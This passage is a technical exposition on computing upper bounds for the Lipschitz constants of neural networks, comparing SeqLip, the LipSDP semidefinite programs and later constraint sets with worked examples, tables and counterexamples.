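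Sampled lower bounds can fall far below the true Lipschitz constant, as the same networks show. Ordinary gradient methods can't search for the steepest input of a ReLU network, because the Jacobian is constant within each linear piece and the gradient of its norm is therefore zero. Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape local maxima. On the ten-layer network it found a norm of only 5.77, about a third of the grid value. Taking the largest norm among the data points gave a better bound of 10.04.

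Another reviewer asked whether a network is ever as steep as its Lipschitz constant on real data, or only in unnatural parts of the input space. Across the four networks, the steepest slope at a data point was between 59% and 95% of the grid value. The data therefore included points where these networks came fairly close to the worst case, although two-dimensional data is weak evidence about images.

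### MNIST networks and AlexNet

A grid search is not possible for image classifiers, and their true constant is unknown. Scaman and Virmaux trained convolutional networks of different depths on MNIST, with a ReLU after every convolution except the last. They compared Greedy SeqLip with the largest norm they found by simulated annealing.

| Layers | Product bound | Greedy SeqLip | Annealing | Greedy ÷ annealing |
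|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 15 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 83 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 | 7,600 |

The last column shows the largest factor by which Greedy SeqLip could overestimate the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux think the annealing values are probably too low, since annealing underestimated the constant by a factor of three in two dimensions. If it did the same on the ten-layer network, Greedy SeqLip would still be about 2,500 times too large. For the four-layer network, the estimate is at most 3.4 times the true constant.

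The largest network tested was AlexNet, an image classifier. Its product bound is 3.62 × 10^7. Greedy SeqLip, using 200 singular values per layer, gave 5.45 × 10^6, which is 6.6 times smaller. Even if this were a proven bound, it would be too large to be useful for certification. A margin of 10 would give a certified radius of 1.3 × 10^-6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to one colour value in an 8-bit image is about 3,000 times larger than that radius.

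Scaman and Virmaux leave open whether the AlexNet figures are close to the true constant or far above it. One reviewer, who recommended the paper, thought an improvement of about tenfold was modest because AutoLip probably overestimates by much more. Results on the small networks support this view. On the deepest of them, SeqLip reduced an overestimate of more than 1,000-fold by a factor of 7.8. Fazlyab and colleagues later compared SeqLip with their semidefinite program on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, and the version that gives each neuron its own multiplier produced tighter bounds than SeqLip.

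## LipSDP: turning activation constraints into a semidefinite program

SeqLip searches for the worst combination of activation slopes, and an incomplete search can return a value below the true constant. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead searches for a proof that the output difference is at most some multiple of the input difference, with that multiple as small as possible. Any proof it finds gives an upper bound, even if the multiple could be smaller.

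The search is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the variables must have no negative eigenvalues. Because it is convex, a solver can't get stuck at a local optimum the way Greedy SeqLip can.

### One neuron

Between two inputs to the network, the value going into a given neuron changes by a and the value coming out changes by s. The ratio s/a is the slope of a chord, the line joining two points on the graph of the activation function. An activation function is slope-restricted on [α, β] if every chord has a slope between α and β. For ReLU and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1. Chords can span the kink in ReLU at zero, so that point needs no special treatment.

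If s/a lies between α and β, then s − α·a and s − β·a can't both be positive or both be negative, and so

(s − α·a)·(s − β·a) ≤ 0.

With α = 0 and β = 1 this becomes

s·(a − s) ≥ 0,

which means that the output moves in the same direction as the input, and no further. If the value going into a ReLU rises from −1 to 3, then a = 4 and s = 3, and the product is 3.

LipSDP uses no other information about the neuron, such as its bias or which inputs turn it on. It writes the restriction as a quadratic inequality because the Lipschitz condition, once squared, is also a quadratic inequality in differences. Such inequalities can be added together, and the eigenvalues of a matrix determine whether the sum holds for all vectors.

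### Adding up the neurons

Suppose two inputs to a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W2·φ(W1·x + b1) + b2, differ by Δx. The biases cancel, so the inputs to the hidden neurons differ by W1·Δx. If the outputs of those neurons differ by the vector s, the network's outputs differ by W2·s.

Each neuron i satisfies its own inequality, si·(ai − si) ≥ 0. Multiply it by 2λi, where the multiplier λi is any non-negative number, and add up the results. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the sum is

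2·sᵀ·T·(W1·Δx − s) ≥ 0.

This holds for every pair of inputs and every choice of multipliers. Now suppose some ρ and T satisfy

‖W2·s‖² − ρ·‖Δx‖² + 2·sᵀ·T·(W1·Δx − s) ≤ 0 for all vectors Δx and s.

If Δx and s come from two actual inputs, the last term is at least zero, so the first two terms add up to at most zero. That means ‖W2·s‖² ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖², so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

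The condition is stricter than necessary, since it has to hold for all vectors Δx and s, including those that no pair of inputs produces. In exchange, it is easy to check. Its left-hand side equals vᵀ·M·v, where v stacks Δx on top of s and M is the symmetric matrix with these blocks:

| | Δx | s |
|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | −ρ·I | W1ᵀ·T |
| **s** | T·W1 | W2ᵀ·W2 − 2T |

The left-hand side is at most zero for every v if and only if M has no positive eigenvalue, written M ⪯ 0. The bound then follows from multiplying M ⪯ 0 by vᵀ on the left and v on the right, and dropping the neurons' term because it is non-negative. For a general slope range, the top-left block gains −2αβ·W1ᵀ·T·W1 and the two off-diagonal blocks are multiplied by α + β.

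M is linear in ρ and T, so minimising ρ subject to M ⪯ 0 is an SDP. Solvers meet the constraint only up to a small numerical error, so a careful user will compute the largest eigenvalue of M afterwards.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer two versions with a diagonal T. LipSDP-Neuron gives each neuron its own multiplier. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for each layer, so T is a multiple of the identity matrix there. The Layer version can't give the smaller bound, because LipSDP-Neuron could always choose the same T. (A third version, LipSDP-Network, couples pairs of neurons, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a counterexample to it and restate the theorem for diagonal T.)

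### Solving network A by hand

Network A has W1 = diag(2, 1) and W2 = [1, 2]. Let T = diag(t1, t2). The first step is to remove Δx. For a fixed s, the left-hand side of the condition is largest at Δx = W1ᵀ·T·s/ρ, and substituting this value leaves a condition on s alone:

2T − T·W1·W1ᵀ·T/ρ − W2ᵀ·W2 ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. This matrix is the Schur complement, and the new condition is equivalent to the old one. In network A its first two terms form a diagonal matrix with entries

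d1 = 2·t1 − 4·t1²/ρ and d2 = 2·t2 − t2²/ρ.

The condition therefore says that (s1 + 2·s2)² ≤ d1·s1² + d2·s2² for all s1 and s2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is true exactly when d1 and d2 are positive and

1/d1 + 4/d2 ≤ 1.

Larger values of d1 and d2 make this easier to satisfy. The best choices are t1 = ρ/4, which gives d1 = ρ/4, and t2 = ρ, which gives d2 = ρ. The condition becomes 4/ρ + 4/ρ ≤ 1, so the smallest possible ρ is 8. LipSDP-Neuron returns √8 ≈ 2.83, the true Lipschitz constant.

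With these multipliers, t1 = 2 and t2 = 8, the whole proof fits into one identity that a reader can check by expanding it:

8·‖Δx‖² − (s1 + 2·s2)² = 4·s1·(2·Δx1 − s1) + 16·s2·(Δx2 − s2) + 8·(Δx1 − s1/2)² + 8·(Δx2 − s2)² + (s1 − 2·s2)².

The first two terms on the right are non-negative because of the slope restrictions, and the other three because they are squares. All five are zero when both neurons are on and the input moves along the diagonal (1, 1), which is the steepest direction of network A.

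LipSDP-Layer must use the same multiplier t for both neurons, although the best value is ρ/4 for the first and ρ for the second. Minimising ρ over t numerically gives ρ ≈ 11.68 at t ≈ 4.02, and a bound of about 3.42.

The product bound also corresponds to a choice of multipliers, T = ‖W2‖²·I, with ρ = ‖W1‖²·‖W2‖². The Schur complement then starts with 2T = 2‖W2‖²·I and subtracts two matrices, each at most ‖W2‖²·I, so the result has no negative eigenvalue. This choice is therefore always feasible, and the LipSDP bound is never larger than the product bound.

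At the input (1, 1), f = 4. The last column below gives the distance from this input within which each bound guarantees that f stays above 3.

| Method | Multipliers | ρ | Bound | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2 and 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.354 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 4.02 for both | 11.68 | 3.42 | 0.293 |
| Product bound | 5 for both | 20 | 4.47 | 0.224 |

The choice of T also shows that the program always has a solution. The proof of this in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses half the multiplier, T = ½·‖W2‖²·I, which is just too small. With that T, setting s = (1, 2) in network A cancels the terms in s alone. A small Δx in the right direction then makes the remaining cross term outweigh ρ·‖Δx‖², however large ρ is. Any larger multiple of the identity works.

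### More layers

A network with two hidden layers has two vectors of output changes, s1 for the first hidden layer and s2 for the second. The values going into the second layer change by W2·s1, and the network's output changes by W3·s2. Each layer contributes its own sum of weighted inequalities, with diagonal matrices T1 and T2, and the condition becomes

‖W3·s2‖² − ρ·‖Δx‖² + 2·s1ᵀ·T1·(W1·Δx − s1) + 2·s2ᵀ·T2·(W2·s1 − s2) ≤ 0 for all Δx, s1 and s2.

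As before, the last two terms are non-negative for any pair of actual inputs, which leaves ‖W3·s2‖² ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖². The matrix now has three rows of blocks:

| | Δx | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | −ρ·I | W1ᵀ·T1 | 0 |
| **s1** | T1·W1 | −2·T1 | W2ᵀ·T2 |
| **s2** | 0 | T2·W2 | W3ᵀ·W3 − 2·T2 |

Each further hidden layer adds a row and a column of blocks. Only neighbouring layers share a block, so all blocks are zero except those on the diagonal and next to it. Fazlyab and colleagues write this matrix more compactly by stacking all the layers into one large vector. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, expand it and point out that the layer-by-layer interpretation also covers networks with skip connections.

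The function x − ReLU(x) is a small example of such a network. The rule for residual blocks gives 2, but the slope of the function is never more than 1. If s is the change in the ReLU's output, the whole function changes by Δx − s, and

Δx² − (Δx − s)² = 2·s·(Δx − s) + s² ≥ 0.

So LipSDP gives the exact constant, 1. Unlike AutoLip, it keeps the signs of the two branches.

Solving one program for the whole network is never worse than splitting the network into parts and multiplying their bounds. Suppose the output of the first part changes by u, and one solution proves ‖u‖² ≤ ρ1·‖Δx‖² while another proves ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ2·‖u‖² for the rest. Multiply the first solution's inequality by ρ2 and add the second. The terms in u cancel, and the sum is a valid solution for the whole network with ρ = ρ1·ρ2. (If there is an activation layer at the join, setting its multipliers to 1 proves that it doesn't lengthen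 the difference, so the argument still works.)

The product bound is the extreme case in which every layer is its own part, so LipSDP is never worse than the product bound at any depth. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give the multipliers that recover the product bound. In the scaling used here, each layer's multiplier is the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices. With one hidden layer this is ‖W2‖², as before.

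The code that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) published includes an example of how much splitting a network loosens the bound. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons, two outputs and random weights. LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 36.48 for the whole network and 37.67, or 3% more, when the network is split into parts of two layers. LipSDP-Layer gives 39.84 for the whole network, 9% more than LipSDP-Neuron. This is an easy case because all the weights are positive, so the contributions of different neurons never cancel.

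### Why LipSDP cannot go below the free-slope maximum

LipSDP can never return less than the free-slope maximum, in which every activation slope varies independently in [0,1]. To see this, take any ρ and T that satisfy the condition for one hidden layer, any diagonal matrix D with entries in [0,1], and any Δx. The condition holds for all vectors s, so it holds for s = D·W1·Δx. With this choice, neuron i has si = di·ai, and its inequality becomes

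si·(ai − si) = di·(1 − di)·ai² ≥ 0.

The neurons' term is again non-negative, so ‖W2·D·W1·Δx‖² ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖². Since D and Δx were arbitrary, √ρ is at least the norm of W2·D·W1 for every permitted D. For a deeper network, choose s1 = D1·W1·Δx and then s2 = D2·W2·s1, and so on. The order is therefore

true constant ≤ free-slope maximum ≤ LipSDP-Neuron ≤ LipSDP-Layer ≤ product bound.

LipSDP therefore can't be exact if the worst slopes never occur together. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is again the identity function, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its derivative is 2 − d1 − d2, where d1 and d2 are the slopes of the two ReLUs. If those slopes could vary independently, the derivative could be as large as 2. LipSDP returns 2, which is half of AutoLip's 4 but twice the true value.

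With one hidden layer, exact SeqLip computes the free-slope maximum, so LipSDP's bound is never tighter and is sometimes looser. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and three ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart, and its output is the sum of the three neurons. The sum of any two weight vectors also has length 1, and the sum of all three is zero, so the free-slope maximum is 1.

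By symmetry, we can set the three multipliers in LipSDP equal, so T = t·I. For s = (1, 1, 1), the Schur complement condition becomes 2t ≥ 3. For any s perpendicular to that vector, it becomes ρ ≥ 3t/4. The smallest ρ is therefore 9/8, reached at t = 3/2, and the bound is √(9/8) ≈ 1.061, about 6% above SeqLip's.

Wang and colleagues show how large this excess can be when the network has one hidden layer and a single output. The gradient is then A·d, where d is the vector of slopes and A combines the two weight matrices. Maximising ‖A·d‖² over slopes of 0 or 1 is equivalent to choosing signs, each +1 or −1, that maximise a weighted sum of their products. This is hard in general, because it includes problems such as splitting a graph's points into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

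The usual way to make such a problem tractable is to replace each sign with a unit vector and each product of signs with the inner product of the two vectors. The result is an SDP. Wang and colleagues prove that LipSDP-Neuron is its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value, and the two programs gave the same numbers in their experiments on networks with one hidden layer. Nesterov proved in 1998 that the relaxed maximum is at most π/2 times the true maximum. Taking square roots shows that the LipSDP-Neuron bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the free-slope maximum.

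An efficient algorithm probably can't improve on that factor. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that approximating the closely related matrix-norm problem any better is NP-hard. Syed and Hu describe LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, as does *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024). The hardness result supports this description for networks with one hidden layer, at least among methods that leave the slopes free. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues only conjecture that LipSDP is hard to improve on.

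### Why it usually beats SeqLip on deeper networks

SeqLip loses accuracy where it splits the network into pairs of layers. LipSDP may lose a little on each layer through the relaxation, but it keeps all layers in one inequality. The vector s1 is both the output change of the first hidden layer and the input change of the second, so the stretching in both layers has to be consistent with the same vector.

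The network that inserts diag(4, 1) and two more ReLU neurons into network A shows the difference. Its true constant is √68 ≈ 8.25, and SeqLip gives 11.31. To solve LipSDP-Neuron, apply the Schur complement twice, first to remove Δx and then to remove s1. As in network A, each neuron has a best multiplier, and the final condition is

64/ρ + 4/ρ ≤ 1.

The smallest ρ is 68, so LipSDP-Neuron is exact here. The multipliers are 17 and 68 in the first hidden layer, and 17/16 and 68 in the second.

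LipSDP isn't guaranteed to give a tighter bound than SeqLip on every deep network. If we add a second hidden layer with one ReLU of weight 1 to the three-neuron network, SeqLip still gives 1 and LipSDP still gives 1.061. But the relaxation loosens the bound by at most 25% in the case that Wang and colleagues analyse, whereas SeqLip can loosen its bound at every cut, and those losses multiply. We therefore expect LipSDP to be tighter for networks with many layers.

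### Choosing the right slope range

Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid with ReLU and tanh as slope-restricted on [0,1] in both their paper and their code. This interval is valid but wider than necessary, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, the value Pauli and colleagues give for β.

With α = 0, a neuron's inequality is s·(β·a − s) ≥ 0. Substituting s = β·s′ gives β²·s′·(a − s′) ≥ 0, which is the ordinary [0,1] inequality for s′. A network with slopes in [0, β] therefore has the same LipSDP bound as a network with slopes in [0,1] whose next weight matrix is multiplied by β. The sigmoid has β = 1/4, so using [0,1] instead makes the bound exactly four times larger for each hidden layer, or 1,024 times larger with five hidden layers. This mistake is easy to avoid because α and β are settings in the code.

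*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026), which applies LipSDP to a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid, also notes that tighter slope ranges have given significantly tighter bounds. Each contingency involves only some of the network's inputs and needs its own bound, which can be computed by keeping only the columns of W1 for those inputs.

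The single-neuron inequality doesn't apply to activations that mix several coordinates, such as MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. One can rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs and skip connections, but *Novel Quadratic Constraints* reports that LipSDP then fails to recover MaxMin's known Lipschitz constant of 1.

### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with SeqLip and CPLip on networks trained to classify MNIST digits, each with five hidden layers and a test accuracy above 97%. CPLip, a method of Combettes and Pesquet, uses the fact that ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|. Each slope matrix D can therefore be written as ½·(I + R), where the entries of R lie between −1 and 1. Expanding the Jacobian produces one term for every way of choosing I or R in each activation layer, and CPLip bounds the terms separately. For network A the result is ½·(2.83 + 4.47) = 3.65, which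 is a little worse than LipSDP-Layer. CPLip scales well with width but poorly with depth, because the number of terms doubles with every hidden layer.

LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both competitors, SeqLip and CPLip. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020), which proposes a rival method, also describes LipSDP as better in practice than these two. Fazlyab and colleagues claim that their bounds almost equal the true constants. That claim is less secure because it depends on a "naive lower bound" that a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) questioned.

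They also measured how long LipSDP takes, using a commercial solver on a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. For one hidden layer, the times in seconds were:

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 200.9 | 146.1 |
| 3,000 | 734.6 | 473.3 |

LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long when the number of neurons increased sixfold. At 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier instead of 3,000, but it takes only about a third less time. The matrix is the same size in both versions, with a row for every input and every hidden neuron. It therefore grows with both depth and width, a limitation that *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) still mentions.

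The largest network in the timing tests had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues split it into parts of five layers and multiplied the parts' bounds. LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes this way and LipSDP-Layer about 4, but splitting brings back some of the looseness of the product bound wherever two parts meet. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper overstated the importance of splitting, since any method that bounds a Lipschitz constant can be applied to parts of a network in parallel.

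### Robust training and the choice of norm

Fazlyab and colleagues also tested whether robust training lowers the LipSDP bound. They used Kolter and Wong's method, which trains against a provable limit on what a perturbation can do to the output, and Madry and colleagues' method, which trains on adversarial examples found by gradient steps. On MNIST networks with one hidden layer and at least 95% accuracy, both methods led to lower bounds than ordinary training. In networks with 50 hidden neurons, training against larger perturbations eventually reduced accuracy, and the bound dropped at about the same settings.

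A lower upper bound doesn't by itself prove that the true constant is lower, since the bound might only have become tighter. But *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) compared five methods on MNIST classifiers, including SeqLip, LipSDP and the sampling method CLEVER, and all of them gave lower values after adversarial training. LipSDP stopped with an error on the medium-sized networks in that comparison.

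The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the claims about splitting also pointed out that the experiments mix two norms. LipSDP bounds the effect of a perturbation by its Euclidean length, whereas the robust training and the reported robustness used the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately. *Sparse polynomial optimization* notes that multiplying the Euclidean bound by the square root of the number of inputs gives a bound for the maximum norm. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this makes the bound 28 times larger.

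Wang and colleagues avoid the conversion with GeoLIP, a tool that builds the maximum norm into the program. It limits the squared change in each input to at most 1 and gives each of these constraints its own multiplier, as it does for each neuron. On an MNIST network with 16 hidden neurons, GeoLIP gave a bound of 185.2. An exhaustive search found a free-slope maximum of 175.2. The steepest of 200,000 sampled inputs reached the same value, so 175.2 is also this network's true constant, and GeoLIP's bound is less than 6% above it.

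On an eight-layer network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, GeoLIP gave an upper bound of 8,327. The product of the layers' norms was 82 million, almost 10,000 times larger. Sampling gave a lower bound of 1,131, so GeoLIP's bound is at most 7.4 times the true constant.

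## Which further constraints on the activations are valid

LipSDP has one inequality for each neuron and none that links two neurons. Adding true inequalities about the activations gives the solver more to combine, so the bound can only stay the same or get smaller. A false inequality can also make the result smaller, but then it may no longer be an upper bound. LipSDP-Network, the version of LipSDP that couples neurons, has this problem because it uses a false inequality.

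### Coupling neurons that share an activation function

All the neurons in a network usually apply the same function φ. Suppose that, for some input to the network, neurons i and j receive the values qi and qj and return pi = φ(qi) and pj = φ(qj). Both points lie on the graph of φ, so the line joining them is a chord, and the slope restriction gives

(pi − pj)·((qi − qj) − (pi − pj)) ≥ 0.

LipSDP-Network uses an inequality of this form for every pair of neurons, but applies it to the changes between two inputs. If a and s are again the changes in the values going into and coming out of the neurons, it requires

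(si − sj)·((ai − aj) − (si − sj)) ≥ 0.

Each pair gets its own multiplier, so the matrix T is no longer diagonal.

This second inequality is false in general. The change in neuron i follows one chord of φ and the change in neuron j follows another, and the two chords can have different slopes. Pauli and colleagues give an example with two ReLU neurons that receive (0, 1) for one input and (−1.5, 0) for another. Then a = (1.5, 1) and s = (0, 1), and the left-hand side is (−1)·(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. The matrix form of the inequality doubles this to −3. (Pauli and colleagues print −2, apparently a slip, but only the sign matters.)

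They also show what the error does to a bound. Their network has one input and two tanh neurons:

f(x) = tanh(1 + x) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5.

The network approximates the cosine to within 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. In this version of the weights, both neurons receive −x plus a constant, so a1 = a2 for every pair of inputs. The coupling inequality then becomes −(s1 − s2)² ≥ 0, which holds only if s1 = s2. Since the network's output changes by s2 − s1, the inequality wrongly implies that the output never changes, and LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound. LipSDP-Neuron returns 1 for the same network, a valid bound that is about 7% too high.

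The error doesn't affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, because their T is diagonal. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* confirms this in a footnote. However, numbers from LipSDP-Network can't be used to certify a Lipschitz bound.

### The complete set of constraints for ReLU

In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) determine whether there is any valid way to link the changes in different ReLU neurons. They work out exactly which quadratic inequalities in a and s are true.

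They write each value going into a neuron as a sign times a size. The neuron outputs the size if the sign is positive and zero if it is negative. Two inputs to n neurons give 2n sizes, and once the signs are fixed, a and s are linear functions of those sizes. A quadratic inequality in a and s therefore becomes a quadratic inequality in the sizes, which has to hold only when the sizes are non-negative. Each input has 2^n possible sign patterns, so there are 4^n pairs to check, and the original inequality is valid if and only if it passes every check.

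Each check tests whether a matrix is copositive. A symmetric matrix P is copositive if xᵀ·P·x ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries. This is weaker than having no negative eigenvalue, which requires the same inequality for all vectors. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive because xᵀ·P·x = 2·x1·x2, which is non-negative whenever x1 and x2 are, but one of its eigenvalues is −1.

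Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in general. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead use a standard stricter condition, which requires P to be the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, and an SDP solver can handle the condition. Every copositive matrix with at most four rows can be written this way, but some with five or more rows can't. Excluding those matrices only discards valid inequalities, so it can make the bound larger but never invalid.

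The number of checks is a more serious obstacle, because it grows from 64 for three neurons to about 10^12 for 20. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore tested the method on a small network with three inputs, a first hidden layer of two neurons, a second of one neuron, and two outputs.

| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP with one inequality per neuron | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, with the substitute for copositivity | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |
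| Largest ratio among 10 million random pairs of inputs | 1.1817 | not reported |

The bound falls by 5.7% and matches the sampled lower bound to all the digits shown. It also equals the free-slope maximum, computed from the weights with all three slopes set to 1, so the complete set removes the relaxation gap here.

For a ReLU network, no set of valid constraints on the changes alone can bring the bound below the free-slope maximum, even if the true constant is lower. When the input to a ReLU changes by ai, the output can change by any fraction di of ai between 0 and 1, depending on where the change starts relative to the kink. The starting points of different neurons can be chosen separately, so every combination of fractions occurs for some pair of vectors going into the activation layer. A valid inequality in a and s has to allow all of these combinations, so the argument that keeps LipSDP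 above the free-slope maximum applies to any set of such inequalities. The fact that ReLU neurons share an activation function therefore adds no further constraint on their changes. The complete set tightens the bound only by making better use of the individual slope restrictions.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also looked for constraints that would avoid the 4^n checks. They found one for pairs of neurons:

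(ai − aj)² + 2·si·sj ≥ 0.

If ai and aj have the same sign, so do si and sj, and both terms are non-negative. If ai and aj have opposite signs, si·sj is at least ai·aj, so the left-hand side is at least ai² + aj². This coupling is valid, but adding it to LipSDP did not change the small network's bound of 1.2528.

### Constraints on the values at a single input

Constraints on the activation values themselves can be stronger than constraints on changes in them. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) start from three facts that together define the output p of a ReLU with input q: p is non-negative, p − q is non-negative, and their product is zero. They put the number 1 and the values of p − q and p for all neurons in one vector. This vector has no negative entries, so every copositive matrix gives a valid inequality for it. They can also add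 the equations p(p − q) = 0 with multipliers of either sign.

The pairwise coupling from LipSDP-Network is valid in this setting because it compares two neurons at the same input. The copositive matrices include this constraint and the O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers, which come from 1960s control theory. The constraints also depend on the biases, which cancel when LipSDP takes differences.

In exchange, the result applies only near one chosen input. Ebihara and colleagues bound how far the output can move from its value at that input when the perturbation has at most a given length. They call this distance the local Lipschitz constant, although they do not divide it by the length of the perturbation. Copositivity again needs a substitute, so they use only matrices with no negative entries, which are enough to include the older constraints.

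For a random network with six ReLU neurons and perturbations of length up to 0.1, their bound on how far the output can move is 0.1088. They found a perturbation that moves the output by that amount, so the bound can't be improved. However, they didn't compute a bound for this network with the older constraints, so the example doesn't show how much the copositive constraints tighten it.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues do make such a comparison, for a feedback loop containing four ReLU neurons. They derive a complete set of constraints for the values at one input, which needs 2^n checks, and increase a factor α that scales the neurons' effect on the loop. With the previously known constraints, they can prove that the loop is stable for α up to about 0.70, and with the complete set, up to about 1.10. Only ReLU and its mirror image −ReLU(−x) satisfy the complete set. No quadratic inequality that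 ReLU satisfies can exclude the mirror image, because reversing all signs doesn't change the value of a quadratic form.

### Activations that sort or reflect

Some activation functions don't act on each neuron separately. GroupSort sorts the values within groups of neurons, and MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants like these functions because they only rearrange values, whereas ReLU can discard part of a signal. The Householder activation also generalises MaxMin. It reflects a group's vector in a fixed plane if the vector is on one side of that plane, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

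LipSDP's one-neuron inequality fails for these functions. If the input to MaxMin changes from (0, 1) to (0, −1), the first output falls from 1 to 0 although the first input hasn't changed, so no finite slope describes the change. *Novel Quadratic Constraints* replaces the inequality with two facts about each group. First, sorting never increases the Euclidean distance between two vectors, because two lists of numbers are closest when both are in the same order. This gives an inequality with a non-negative multiplier. Second, sorting preserves the sum of the values. This gives an equation, so its multipliers can have either sign. Householder preserves the part of the vector parallel to the plane instead of the sum.

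With one hidden layer, the SDP becomes particularly simple. It looks for a matrix T of the permitted form and the smallest ρ such that

W2ᵀ·W2 ⪯ T and W1ᵀ·T·W1 ⪯ ρ·I.

Here T defines a weighted length for changes in the hidden layer, and the activation can't increase this length. The first condition bounds the output change by this length, and the second bounds the length by the input change. Choosing T = ‖W2‖²·I gives the product bound.

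*Novel Quadratic Constraints* tests the method on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST and compares it with LipSDP on an equivalent ReLU network. That network comes from writing

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and min(x1, x2) = x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1).

The layer counts in this table include the output layer.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | New constraints | LipSDP with two ReLUs per pair | Product bound |
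|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 8 layers, 32 units | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536.04 | 24,271 | not reported | 74,167 |

The new constraints improve on the product bound by 4% for the smallest network and by a factor of about three for the deepest. LipSDP does worse than the product bound in the first two rows because it allows both ReLUs in a pair to be on at once. This never happens, since they receive opposite values. If both were on, both outputs would follow x1, and a single MaxMin pair would have a bound of √2 instead of 1.

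This loss comes from the choice of ReLU network and is easy to avoid. The minimum is also x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), so one ReLU is enough for both outputs. If a is the change in x1 − x2 and s is the change in the ReLU's output, the two outputs of MaxMin change by Δx2 + s and Δx1 − s. Expanding the squares gives

‖Δx‖² − ‖Δoutput‖² = 2·s·(a − s) ≥ 0,

so ordinary LipSDP proves that MaxMin has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In a deeper network, this version is at least as tight as the new MaxMin constraints: it preserves the sum of each pair automatically, and its neuron inequality is the same as the distance inequality for the pair. The Householder activation also needs only one ReLU per group. The new constraints are therefore most useful for GroupSort with larger groups, which would take several layers of MaxMin to reproduce.

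### Residual and implicit networks

The same constraints work in other architectures, because an SDP of this kind requires only a description of how the changes going into each activation depend on the other changes. In a residual network, the change entering a later block is Δx plus the contributions of all earlier blocks. This dependence is still linear, but the matrix in the SDP has non-zero entries linking every pair of layers instead of only neighbours.

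Implicit networks define their hidden state by an equation instead of a sequence of layers. In a deep equilibrium model, the state z solves an equation such as z = φ(W·z + U·x + b). If x changes by Δx and z by Δz, the activation's input changes by W·Δz + U·Δx and its output changes by Δz, so the constraints apply directly.

A one-neuron example is z = ReLU(z/2 + x), whose solution is 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The slope restriction gives

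Δz·(Δx − Δz/2) ≥ 0,

and therefore |Δz| ≤ 2·|Δx|, which is the exact constant. Revay and colleagues published an SDP for deep equilibrium models with slope-restricted activations in 2020. *Novel Quadratic Constraints* adapts it to GroupSort and Householder by exchanging the constraints, and does the same for neural ordinary differential equations, in which the hidden state changes continuously over time.

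### GeoLIP and the maximum norm

GeoLIP, the version of LipSDP for the maximum norm, adds constraints on the input instead of the activations. In a network with one output, the output rises most when every input moves by the full amount allowed in the direction that raises it, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute partial derivatives. In network A this sum is 2 + 2 = 4.

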